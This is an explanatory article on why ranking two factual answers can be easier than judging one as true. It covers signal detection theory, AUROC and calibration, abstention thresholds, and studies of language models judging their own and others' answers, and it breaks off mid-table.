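# Relative and absolute judgements of truth: why ranking two answers can be easier than rating one answer as true

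## Two tasks: ranking answers and judging one answer

A person or a computer program can judge factual answers in two ways. In a pairwise (or relative) judgement, the judge decides which of two answers is more likely to be true. In a pointwise (or absolute) judgement, the judge gives a verdict or a score for one answer without reference to another. Both draw on the same knowledge of the world, but a judge can be good at one and poor at the other.

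The difference matters in practice because developers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and, increasingly, to judge answers. A model can judge other models' answers or check its own, which is called self-verification. Models often do better at comparing two answers than at judging whether one is true, partly because a comparison doesn't require a cut-off for calling an answer true.

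### Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" might have three candidate answers: Canberra, which is right, and Sydney and Melbourne, which are wrong. "Canberra or Sydney?" is a pairwise question. A judge only has to find Canberra even slightly more plausible than Sydney to get it right. "Is it Sydney?" is a pointwise question, and it is less clearly defined. The judge has to decide whether the case for Sydney is good enough, which requires a threshold, a level of evidence above which the judge calls an answer true.

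A poor judge who sees the answers one at a time might give Canberra a score of 0.80, Sydney 0.60 and Melbourne 0.30. These scores make no sense together as probabilities, since they add up to 1.70 and only one city can be the capital, but a judge who looks at each answer alone can easily make this mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge calls both Canberra and Sydney true. With 0.7, every verdict is right, and with 0.9, the judge rejects all three cities, even the correct one. Canberra ranks first in every case, because changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

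Three candidates make three possible pairs. Canberra–Sydney and Canberra–Melbourne are mixed pairs, meaning that exactly one of the two answers to the same question is true. In Sydney–Melbourne both answers are false, so a false answer wins whichever one the judge picks. The judge above picks Sydney, while someone who remembers that the federal parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927 might pick Melbourne. Pairs that are not mixed are common in practice. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared many models' answers to questions from five standard tests, and in almost 60% of their pairs both answers were right or both were wrong.

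For the pairwise task in the same study, Remeli and Hardt showed a judge model two answers and asked which one it was "more confident in that it answers the question correctly". For the pointwise task, they showed it one answer and had it choose between correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a pairwise prompt that allows ties, and shows the judge each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. An answer scores 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, averaged over the two rounds. If the judge picks Canberra when it is listed first and calls a tie when it is listed second, Canberra scores 0.75. For the pointwise task, the judge gives a number between 0.0 (certainly wrong) and 1.0 (certainly correct).

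We can also get a pointwise score without asking the model to write a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True). If a model shown "Sydney" puts 30% on "true" and 70% on "false", its P(True) for Sydney is 0.30.

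### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, not on the evidence about Australia. This is easiest to see when a model can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling a model the scoring rule along with the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining 0.75. The threshold then equals the reward for abstaining, so the model should answer if its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. At 80% it should answer, but at 60% it should abstain, because answering would earn only 0.60 points on average.

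The same rule works with penalties. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. With a 60% chance of being correct, the expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With an 80% chance, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. The break-even point is again 75%. In general, a penalty of L for an error gives a threshold of L/(1 + L), so raising the penalty from 3 to 9 moves the threshold to 90%. A model with an 80% chance of being correct should now abstain, even though its knowledge of Australia's capital hasn't changed and it would still rank Canberra above Sydney.

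Applying a threshold is a skill of its own. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions with a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold. Larger models do better, though not well. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tried abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon points out that at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question.

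### Discrimination and calibration

A judge's scores can be assessed for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true answers from false ones, whatever the threshold. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are true.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true answer scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. If a judge gives two true answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two false answers 0.7 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that false answers outscore true ones more often than the reverse. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of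 true answers accepted against the share of false answers accepted as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the area under it equals the chance defined above.

AUROC is therefore a pairwise measure of pointwise scores. It differs from the success rate on mixed pairs because it also compares answers to different questions. For example, it can depend on whether "Canberra" scores higher than a false date for the fall of Constantinople.

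If a judge is calibrated, about seventy of every hundred answers it scores at 0.7 are true. A calibrated judge can still be useless for telling true answers from false ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that states a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but gives it an AUROC of only 0.5.

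A judge can also discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. Suppose half the answers are true, and the judge gives every true answer 0.95 and every false answer 0.90. Every true answer scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1, but the answers with a stated 90% chance of being true are never true. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) works through a similar case with 0.99 and 0.9. The Brier score, a common overall measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. This judge scores (0.05² + 0.90²)/2, or about 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by saying 0.5 every time.

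Yet the 0.95/0.90 judge is much better than the other at ranking. Given a true answer and a false one, it always picks the true one. When it judges answers one at a time with a threshold of 0.5, it calls them all true, including Sydney and Melbourne. With a threshold of 0.92, it makes no mistakes. Its scores contain enough information to separate true answers from false ones, but someone could only learn where to set the threshold by checking a number of those scores against known answers.

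Real models are far from separating true and false answers perfectly, so good calibration and a well-placed threshold are not enough to remove errors without losing true answers. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its true answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The simulated scores were shaped to resemble a published calibration curve, and a different shape would change the exact percentages. But some loss is unavoidable whenever true and false answers share the same scores, because no threshold can separate them.

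### From scores to wins: the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons are often noisy. The same judge may prefer Canberra on one occasion and Sydney on another. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is a formula that deals with this by giving each item a hidden score and turning differences between scores into chances of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If Canberra has a score of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0, Canberra beats Sydney with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73, and beats Melbourne with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.88. If two answers have equal scores, each wins with probability 0.5.

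In practice, people work backwards from many comparisons to find the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Remeli and Hardt did this to rank whole models, with each model's score representing its general strength. Chess ratings use much the same idea.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the three cities exactly the same chances, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself and doesn't mean "true". The formula also gives Sydney a 0.73 probability of beating Melbourne, the same as Canberra's probability of beating Sydney, even though only Canberra is a true answer.

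### Where each task occurs

Choosing among sampled answers requires only a relative judgement. In best-of-N, a system draws several answers to one question from a model and keeps the one that looks best. Even if it scores each answer separately, only the order matters, so scores of 0.95 and 0.90 lead to the same choice as 0.9 and 0.1. Labelling preference data is also relative. People or models mark the better of two answers, and developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers to help train another model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise settings as central to collecting preference data, and pointwise scoring as particularly important where the judgement has to be absolute, as in grading a student's solution. Deciding whether to answer at all is absolute, because the system has to judge a single answer and either give it or withhold it. In *Can Language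 Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model proposes an answer and a separate step estimates the probability that it is correct. The user sees the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Fact-checking is absolute for the same reason. A checker given the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has no other claim to compare it with and has to call it true or false.

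### Truth and quality

So far the judge's question has been which answer is true, but many pairwise studies ask which answer is *better*. For example, when the question is what the capital of Australia is, one answer might be just "Canberra" and the other a friendly, well-organised paragraph on why it is Sydney. A judge asked which answer is true should pick "Canberra", but a judge asked which is better might pick the paragraph, because they have to weigh accuracy against helpfulness, clarity and completeness.

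In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of model answers in seven languages and chose a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. They called a tie in 13.8% of pairs on overall quality and 72.4% on truthfulness, so in at least 58.6% of pairs they found one answer better overall without finding it more truthful. Most of the overall labels in such data would therefore be wrong if used as labels of truth. The share of truthfulness ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish, and the English requests were mostly open-ended and needed no specialist knowledge, so a set of trivia questions would probably give different results.

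Machine judges also mix the criteria, and each weights them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare some 50,000 pairs of answers, once overall and once on each of 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. They then calculated how heavily each attribute weighed in predicting a model's overall choice. Empathy carried more weight than correctness for one judge, Gemma-3-27B, and following the instructions carried more weight than correctness for its successor, Gemma-4-31B. A user who asks either model for "the better answer" is therefore not getting a verdict on truth, although the weights describe only the models' choices and not how they work internally.

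*MENLO* (2025) found that models judged responses more reliably when they saw two side by side than when they saw one, with a gain of up to 18% in picking the preferred response. The models were judging whether a response read like the work of a native speaker, in 47 languages, so the result is a good reason to expect a similar gain for truth but doesn't prove one. Scores for single answers can also mix truth with other qualities. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for one number from 0 to 100 that covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness together, so a dull true answer and a charming false one could both score 70. Even Remeli and Hardt's pairwise prompt, which ends with a plain question about correctness, begins with an instruction to assess "the quality of the presented answers".

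## Why comparing can be easier: thresholds, shared difficulty and contrast

A judge choosing between Canberra and Sydney doesn't need a threshold, which is one reason why comparing two answers can be easier than judging whether one is true. Psychologists have studied both tasks for decades, mostly with sounds, pictures and words instead of factual answers. Their main tool is signal detection theory, which is simple enough to work through with a few numbers.

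### Noisy impressions

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with an observer looking down a foggy street. They hear what might be footsteps, half-see a shape, and have to decide whether a person is there. The theory assumes that this evidence adds up to a single number, which is higher on average when someone is there. The number also varies by chance, so an empty street sometimes produces a higher number than an occupied one. The observer picks a threshold and says yes whenever the number is above it.

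For a judge of factual answers, the number is an impression of how true an answer seems. Suppose impressions of false answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, written N(0,1). Impressions of true answers follow the same curve moved up by 1, written N(1,1). The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and here it is 1. The curves overlap so much that about 16% of false answers seem more true than the average true answer.

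If half the answers are true, the best threshold is 0.5, where the two curves cross. The judge then accepts 69% of the true answers and rejects 69% of the false ones, so 69% of the verdicts are right. If the threshold moves down by one standard deviation, to −0.5, the judge accepts 93% of the true answers but rejects only 31% of the false ones. Only 62% of the verdicts are then right, even though the judge's impressions are as good as before.

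The best threshold depends on how common true answers are and how bad each kind of mistake is. An impression of x is exp(x − 0.5) times as likely to come from a true answer as from a false one. If only a quarter of the answers are true, this ratio has to reach 3 before an answer is as likely to be true as false, so the best threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.6. A judge who sees equal numbers of true and false answers but wants to be 75% sure before accepting one also needs a threshold of 1.6. Landy reports that people typically move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and he cites experiments in which it drifted during a session. He also points out that airport baggage screeners have a reason to set a high threshold, because bombs are very rare, and a reason to set a low one, because missing a bomb would be a disaster.

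### Comparing two impressions

The same judge now sees a mixed pair and picks whichever answer seems more true. The true answer's impression is higher by 1 on average. The difference between the two impressions (true minus false) is noisier than either alone because their variances (squared standard deviations) add. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The judge picks the true answer whenever the difference is above zero, which happens 76% of the time, even if their threshold for single answers is far too low.

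Of the 14 points between 62% and 76%, seven come from avoiding a bad threshold. The other seven, from 69% to 76%, remain even when the threshold is perfect, and they come from having a second piece of evidence. The first impression minus the second averages +1 if the true answer is listed first and −1 if it is listed second. These averages are 2 apart and the difference has noise of √2, so the separation is 2/√2 = √2 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a single answer. This is the square-root-of-two advantage of forced choice, which is what psychologists call a test where people have to pick one of the options. A judge could get the same advantage without comparing answers, by averaging two independent impressions of one answer, which would also make 76% of single verdicts right.

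A comparison also has a cut-off, between "the first answer" and "the second answer". The judge knows in advance that it belongs at a difference of zero, but may not keep it there. Suppose the judge in the example adds 1 to whichever answer comes first. They are right 92% of the time when the true answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 71% overall. Showing every pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring either answer. But if the judge only names a winner each time and a split result counts as half, the score stays at 71% because so many pairs end in a tie.

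### Green's area theorem

The 76% is also the area under the judge's ROC curve. In 1964 the psychologist David Green proved that the area under the curve for single verdicts always equals the share of correct choices an unbiased judge makes between a true and a false item. The proof is short, and the four scores used earlier to explain AUROC (true answers at 0.9 and 0.6, false ones at 0.7 and 0.2) are enough to follow it.

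1. Start with the threshold above every score and lower it. Each time it passes a true answer, the curve goes up by one step, and each time it passes a false answer, the curve goes right by one step. With two answers of each kind, every step is ½. The curve goes up at 0.9, right at 0.7, up at 0.6 and right at 0.2.
2. Cut the area under the curve into horizontal strips, one for each step up. Each strip belongs to one true answer and runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot.
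3. The width of a strip is the share of false answers that the threshold has not yet passed, which are the ones scoring lower than that true answer. The strip for 0.9 has a width of 1, because both false answers score lower. The strip for 0.6 has a width of ½.
4. Add up the strips: ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. This is the average share of false answers that a true answer beats, or in other words the chance that a random true answer outscores a random false one. A judge who always picks the higher score is right exactly that often.

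If a true and a false answer tie, the curve moves diagonally and the pair adds half as much, which matches a judge who breaks ties by tossing a coin. The result does not depend on the impressions following bell curves. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, single it out for this reason, since most other measures of how well people tell two things apart only work if the impressions have a particular distribution. The theorem does assume that the judge has no position bias, picks the answer that gives the stronger impression, and forms the same impressions in both tasks.

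### Tim and John

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, show how badly a hidden threshold can mislead. In their hypothetical memory test, Tim and John each see 1,000 objects, then call each of those objects and 1,000 new ones "old" or "new". Tim answers "old" for 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, while John does so for 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones. John is right 82.5% of the time and Tim only 70%, and John scores higher on every standard measure based on these four numbers.

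Tim in fact has the better memory, but he says "old" at the slightest feeling of familiarity. Brady and colleagues gave each of his memories one of six strengths, so we can work out how he would have done with other thresholds:

| Tim says "old" if the memory is at least | Old objects called old | New objects called old | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely strong | 200 | 25 | 58.8% |
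| very strong | 700 | 50 | 82.5% |
| fairly strong | 850 | 100 | 87.5% |
| fairly weak (his actual threshold) | 900 | 500 | 70.0% |
| very weak | 950 | 750 | 60.0% |

With a threshold of "fairly strong", Tim beats John on both old and new objects. In a forced-choice test, where each question pairs an old object with a new one, Tim gets 87.8% and John 78.9%, and researchers don't need to know either person's threshold. These numbers are invented, but Brady and colleagues modelled them on a real memory task. They recommend forced choice as the default test for researchers who only want to know who remembers more, or what people remember better.

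With the best threshold, Tim's single verdicts are almost as accurate as his choices (87.5% against 87.8%), unlike those of the judge in the bell-curve example. Most of his memories are either clearly strong or clearly weak, so a well-placed threshold loses little accuracy. For a judge like Tim, comparing helps almost entirely because it doesn't need a threshold.

The same mistake has affected police work. For decades researchers reported that witnesses identified culprits more accurately when they saw the faces in a line-up one at a time rather than all at once, and many police departments changed their procedures. The researchers had measured accuracy by dividing correct identifications by false ones, a ratio that depends heavily on the witness's threshold. Tim's ratio would range from 1.3 to 14 as his threshold moved, even if his memory stayed the same. Brady and colleagues report that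 when others compared whole ROC curves, showing all the faces together was at least as good and possibly better. A line-up is still not a pure comparison, because the culprit may not be in it and the witness has to be able to reject everyone.

### Do people behave like the model?

The square-root-of-two advantage needs more assumptions than Green's theorem. For example, both bell curves must have the same width, but memory researchers usually find that the widths differ. In *Testing signal-detection models of yes/no and two-alternative forced-choice recognition memory* (2009), Jang, Wixted and Huber compared three models on both kinds of test, and the best-fitting model allows the curves for familiar and new items to have different widths.

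Unsurprisingly, the exact figure often fails to hold. Langley (2006), in *d′ is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, did not find it in any of three memory experiments, even though earlier research had suggested that their conditions were ideal for finding it. Older experiments on detecting faint signals had confirmed the figure. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analysed seventeen experiments in which people had to say which of two time intervals contained a signal, and ran a new one comparing this task with two consecutive yes/no judgements at the same timing. The figure failed there too, and they found little evidence that such choices are unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another re-analysis of published data, describes order effects as strong and common.

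Green's theorem has held up better, at least for memory. Eye-tracking had suggested that people sometimes look only at the left-hand word of a pair and decide whether they remember it, instead of comparing the two words. Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, found no sign of this in 63 people who had studied a list of words and then judged both single words and pairs on a six-point confidence scale. Accuracy was 77% when the studied word was on the left and 79% when it was on the right, and ratings of single words predicted the choices well. According to their simulations, they would almost certainly have detected the shortcut if people had used it in a fifth of the pairs. So people can compare two memories much as the theory assumes, but researchers who rely on this should first check for position bias.

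### When every answer to a question seems plausible

So far we have assumed that the judge's impression depends only on the answer and on chance, but it can also depend on the question. Someone who knows a little about Australia will find both Canberra, the capital, and Sydney familiar. Asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, the same person may find the right answer, Ouagadougou, and a wrong one, Bobo-Dioulasso, equally unfamiliar. If familiarity makes an answer seem more true, every answer about Australia will seem more true to this person, and every answer about Burkina Faso less true.

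Suppose the bonus and the penalty are both 1. On average, Canberra now gives an impression of 2, Sydney 1, Ouagadougou 0 and Bobo-Dioulasso −1. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 will usually accept Sydney and reject Ouagadougou. It will also usually choose Sydney when asked which of the two is more likely to be the right answer to its own question. But within each question, the true answer's average impression is still 1 higher than the false one's.

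We can see the effect over many questions by giving each question an offset, which is a random amount with an average of zero, added to the impressions of all its answers. The table shows how often the judge is right.

| | Verdict on one answer | True against false answer, different questions | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, no offset | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Threshold too low by 1, no offset | 62% | 76% | 76% |
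| Best threshold, offset with standard deviation 1 | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Best threshold, offset with standard deviation 2 | 59% | 62% | 76% |

In a mixed pair, both impressions contain the same offset, so subtracting one from the other removes it. When the answers come from different questions, each has its own offset, which adds noise to the comparison. If these offsets have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference rises from 2 to 4, and accuracy falls to 69%.

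A threshold that varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 would lower the accuracy of single verdicts to the same 64%, so we can't tell from those verdicts alone whether a judge has a varying threshold or an offset. We can tell by having the judge compare answers to different questions, where accuracy would stay at 76% with a varying threshold but fall to 69% with an offset.

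The offset also explains how a judge can have an AUROC of 0.69 over many questions and still get 76% of mixed pairs right. A modest AUROC over many questions therefore doesn't rule out good choices between answers to the same question.

### What the other answer adds

A judge facing a mixed pair also knows that exactly one of the answers is true. Someone who has never heard of Canberra but is sure that Sydney isn't the capital can still pick Canberra. Brady and colleagues discuss a similar objection to forced choice, that people might choose the right picture only because they are certain they never saw the other one. They reply that a good score on a yes/no test also depends on recognising new pictures as new.

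Knowing that exactly one of two answers is true helps a judge even when the question is about only one of them. We could tell the judge that either Canberra or Sydney is right, then ask whether Canberra is. In the bell-curve example, a judge who used their impressions of both answers would be right 76% of the time. If a separate coin toss decided whether each answer was true, the judge's impression of Sydney would help in judging Canberra only as a clue to a shared offset. The seven points that the comparison gains over a perfectly placed threshold depend entirely on knowing that exactly one answer is true, and in real pairs both are often true or both false.

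Seeing the other answer can also help the judge find what to check. For example, two paragraphs about Marie Curie might be identical except that one dates her Nobel Prize in Chemistry to 1911 and the other to 1921. A judge who sees only the second paragraph has to check every date, name and place, and may easily miss the error. With both paragraphs, the judge can concentrate on the date. Unlike the effects above, this contrast effect changes the impressions themselves. If checking the right detail halved the noise in the earlier example, the share of correct choices would rise from 76% to 92%. Contrast helps only when the answers differ in a way that bears on their truth. A difference in length or tone could just as easily distract the judge.

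Comparing can be easier because the judge doesn't need a threshold, shared offsets cancel, the judge knows that one answer is true, and the contrast between the answers shows what to check.

### Why not score both answers and compare the scores?

Someone could object that only the contrast requires the judge to see the answers together. If the judge scores each answer separately on a fine scale, a computer can pick the higher score. The computer needs no threshold, any shared offset cancels in the subtraction, and it can use the fact that one answer is true. In the bell-curve example it gets exactly 76%, the same as a direct comparison. Information theory also supports the objection, because scores can always be turned into a ranking and processing data never adds information, so the ranking can't contain more information than the scores.

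The argument depends on the scale being fine enough. If the only scores are true and false, the computer often has to choose at random between two answers with the same verdict. Overall, it is right 69% of the time with the best threshold and 62% with the lower one, which is no better than with single verdicts. A judge who gives nearly every answer top marks, as language models often do, has much the same problem.

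*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments that tested the objection on people. Each used 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Some workers gave a number for every item, such as the distance between two American cities. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number. The researchers turned the first group's numbers into choices, counting ties as half an error. If the objection were right, these choices should have been at least as accurate as the direct ones.

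| What people judged | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, scores compared afterwards | Median time, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s / 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s / 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
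| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s / 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s / 342 s |

Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the taglines. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreements between workers. The city distances are the closest of the seven to a factual question and show by far the largest gap, with people doing barely better than a coin toss when they gave scores.

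Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one in their heads. This seems right for the cities, since most people can picture a map and see that Boston is farther from Miami than Chicago is from Houston, with no idea of either distance in miles. The results don't show that contrast is responsible for the whole gap, though. The objection is correct about perfect scores, but people's scores are imperfect, and putting an impression into numbers can add noise. If it added as much noise as the impressions already had, comparing the scores in the bell-curve example would give the right answer 69% of the time instead of 76%, even if seeing the two answers together didn't change the impressions.

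In the memory experiments that Kellen and colleagues analysed, by contrast, ratings of single words predicted the choices well. This is probably partly because the pairs consisted of unrelated words, such as "lion" and "sea", and the difference between a lion and the sea doesn't show which word was on the list. Two answers to the same question are usually more like the city distances, because the judge can look for facts that favour one over the other.

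A single comparison also contains less information than a good score, since it shows only which item is higher, not by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore combined the judgements of five workers at a time, in 100 random draws, and estimated the actual values for three of the tasks. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks and gave clearly better estimates of the city distances, with an average squared error of 0.17 against 0.33 for scores. For the spelling mistakes, the two methods did about equally well (0.35 against 0.36). Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so the researchers first had to rescale all the estimates to the same range.

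Most published findings favour comparisons, according to *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining ratings with comparisons, which names a single exception, a 2019 paper by Wang and Shah. It still argues for keeping ratings, because most applications collect them by default and have far more of them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) that, apart from constant factors, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgements accumulate. Collecting more judgements therefore doesn't settle which method is better, and the choice depends on how noisy each judgement is. The 2014 paper recommends checking this beforehand by trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

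## How well models judge a single answer of their own

Much of the research on how language models judge their own answers starts from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had learned only to continue text and had not had the extra training that makes a chatbot. In the first experiments, the models chose from a list of answers, and in the last, they judged a single answer of their own.

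### Choosing from a list

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt began with a few solved questions. The prompt had to list the options. Without a list, the probability a model gives to "Washington" as the first US president is hard to interpret, because "George Washington" is also right and the model splits the probability between the two wordings.

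Choosing from a list is a relative judgement with more than two candidates. The model needs no threshold, and one of the options is guaranteed to be right. To test whether the model could also judge each option by itself, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". The choices for the first US president might then be Barack Obama, George Washington and "none of the above", and the model must judge whether Washington is a good enough answer to choose over "none of the above".

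Accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. The threshold is probably only part of the reason, because whenever the replaced option was the right one, the model also lost the chance to recognise the right answer.

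Newer models sometimes choose "none of the above". *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three "decision models", which give probabilities for a list of options, on lists with no correct choice. The models picked "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of lists when the wrong choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. They picked it in only 7% to 37% of lists for cases from the European Court of Human Rights that kept their own wrong choices. The models can reject answers that are obviously out of place, but they often fail to reject tempting ones.

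Smaller open models still do badly when every answer offered is wrong. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time on one set of questions where that was correct, and usually picked a well-known name instead. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), training aimed at this problem raised accuracy to only 57.7%.

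Good calibration on listed options doesn't determine where to set the threshold for withholding an answer. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and the share of right answers, on medical exam questions. For GPT-6 Luna the gap was only about 0.05 to 0.06, and its probabilities were slightly too low. A threshold of 0.9 withheld 82 of its answers, 75 of which were right.

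### True or false?

Kadavath and colleagues then took the right option and one random wrong option from each question, showed them to the model separately instead of in a list, and asked whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Models could therefore judge single answers quite well when someone else supplied them. Exactly half of the answers were true, which may have helped by making 0.5 a natural threshold.

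Judging their own answers was harder for the models. They answered trivia and arithmetic questions, filled in missing words, solved maths word problems and wrote short computer programs, then gave a P(True) for each answer. A random wrong option is often easy to reject, but a model's own wrong answer was plausible enough for it to write. The false answers therefore come mostly from the upper end of their bell curve, where they overlap more with the true ones. Kadavath and colleagues found support for this explanation when they had models judge each other's answers. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily.

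When the prompt included six general, handwritten examples but none from the same test, P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Yet the largest model's scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. In arithmetic, its right answers tended to score higher than its wrong ones, but nearly all of its answers scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted almost all of them.

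Giving the model up to 20 examples from the same test made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less, so the examples mostly taught the model how to use the scale. The model also had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, without which better calibration would have been little use. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gain grew with model size.

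### Five samples, one verdict

Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them. For a question about who the third US president was, they listed five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. They then proposed James Monroe and asked whether that answer was true or false.

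Showing the model a list of sampled answers helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on programs and maths problems with written-out solutions. The list can give the model a better answer to compare against, and it shows how often each answer came up. If Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once, that is weak evidence against Monroe. The researchers compare the method to self-consistency, in which a system samples many answers and looks for agreement. Agreement is harder to see in long answers, since two correct programs can look very different. This may explain the smaller improvement on programs and written-out solutions, but the study didn't test it.

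Long answers can also mislead a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that visible reasoning changed models' verdicts in much the same way whether a model judged its own answer or acted as an outside judge. The misjudgements seem to come more from the reasoning than from a bias towards the model's own answers.

The five-sample question is still absolute, even though the model sees the alternatives. The model can judge the answer "Monroe" false without saying who the third president was. If all five samples are wrong, it can reject them all, whereas a pairwise question about any two would force it to choose one.

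Kadavath and colleagues showed that models judge a single answer better when they also see alternatives. This fits the contrast effect, but they didn't test whether a model could pick the better of two answers. Later papers have nevertheless cited the result as evidence that models judge answers better by comparing them. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), for example, write in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* that Kadavath and colleagues showed models to be "better at making relative judgments of correctness by comparing multiple sampled outputs".

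The score a model gives when choosing among its own answers can be a poor guide to whether the chosen answer is right. One method in *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) has a model select the best of its own samples and uses the score from that selection as its confidence. The selected answers were among the most accurate of any method, but in five of six comparisons the confidence scores were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separate pointwise judgement gave better confidence scores in all five.

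### Better ranking, worse calibration

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested P(True) on five open models with about one to eight billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Each model first chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, averaged over the option's length. The share of probability on that option was the first confidence score. The model then judged whether its chosen answer was true or false, which gave the second score, P(True). The table shows how AUROC and the calibration error changed from the first score to the second.

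| Model | ARC: AUROC | ARC: calibration error | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
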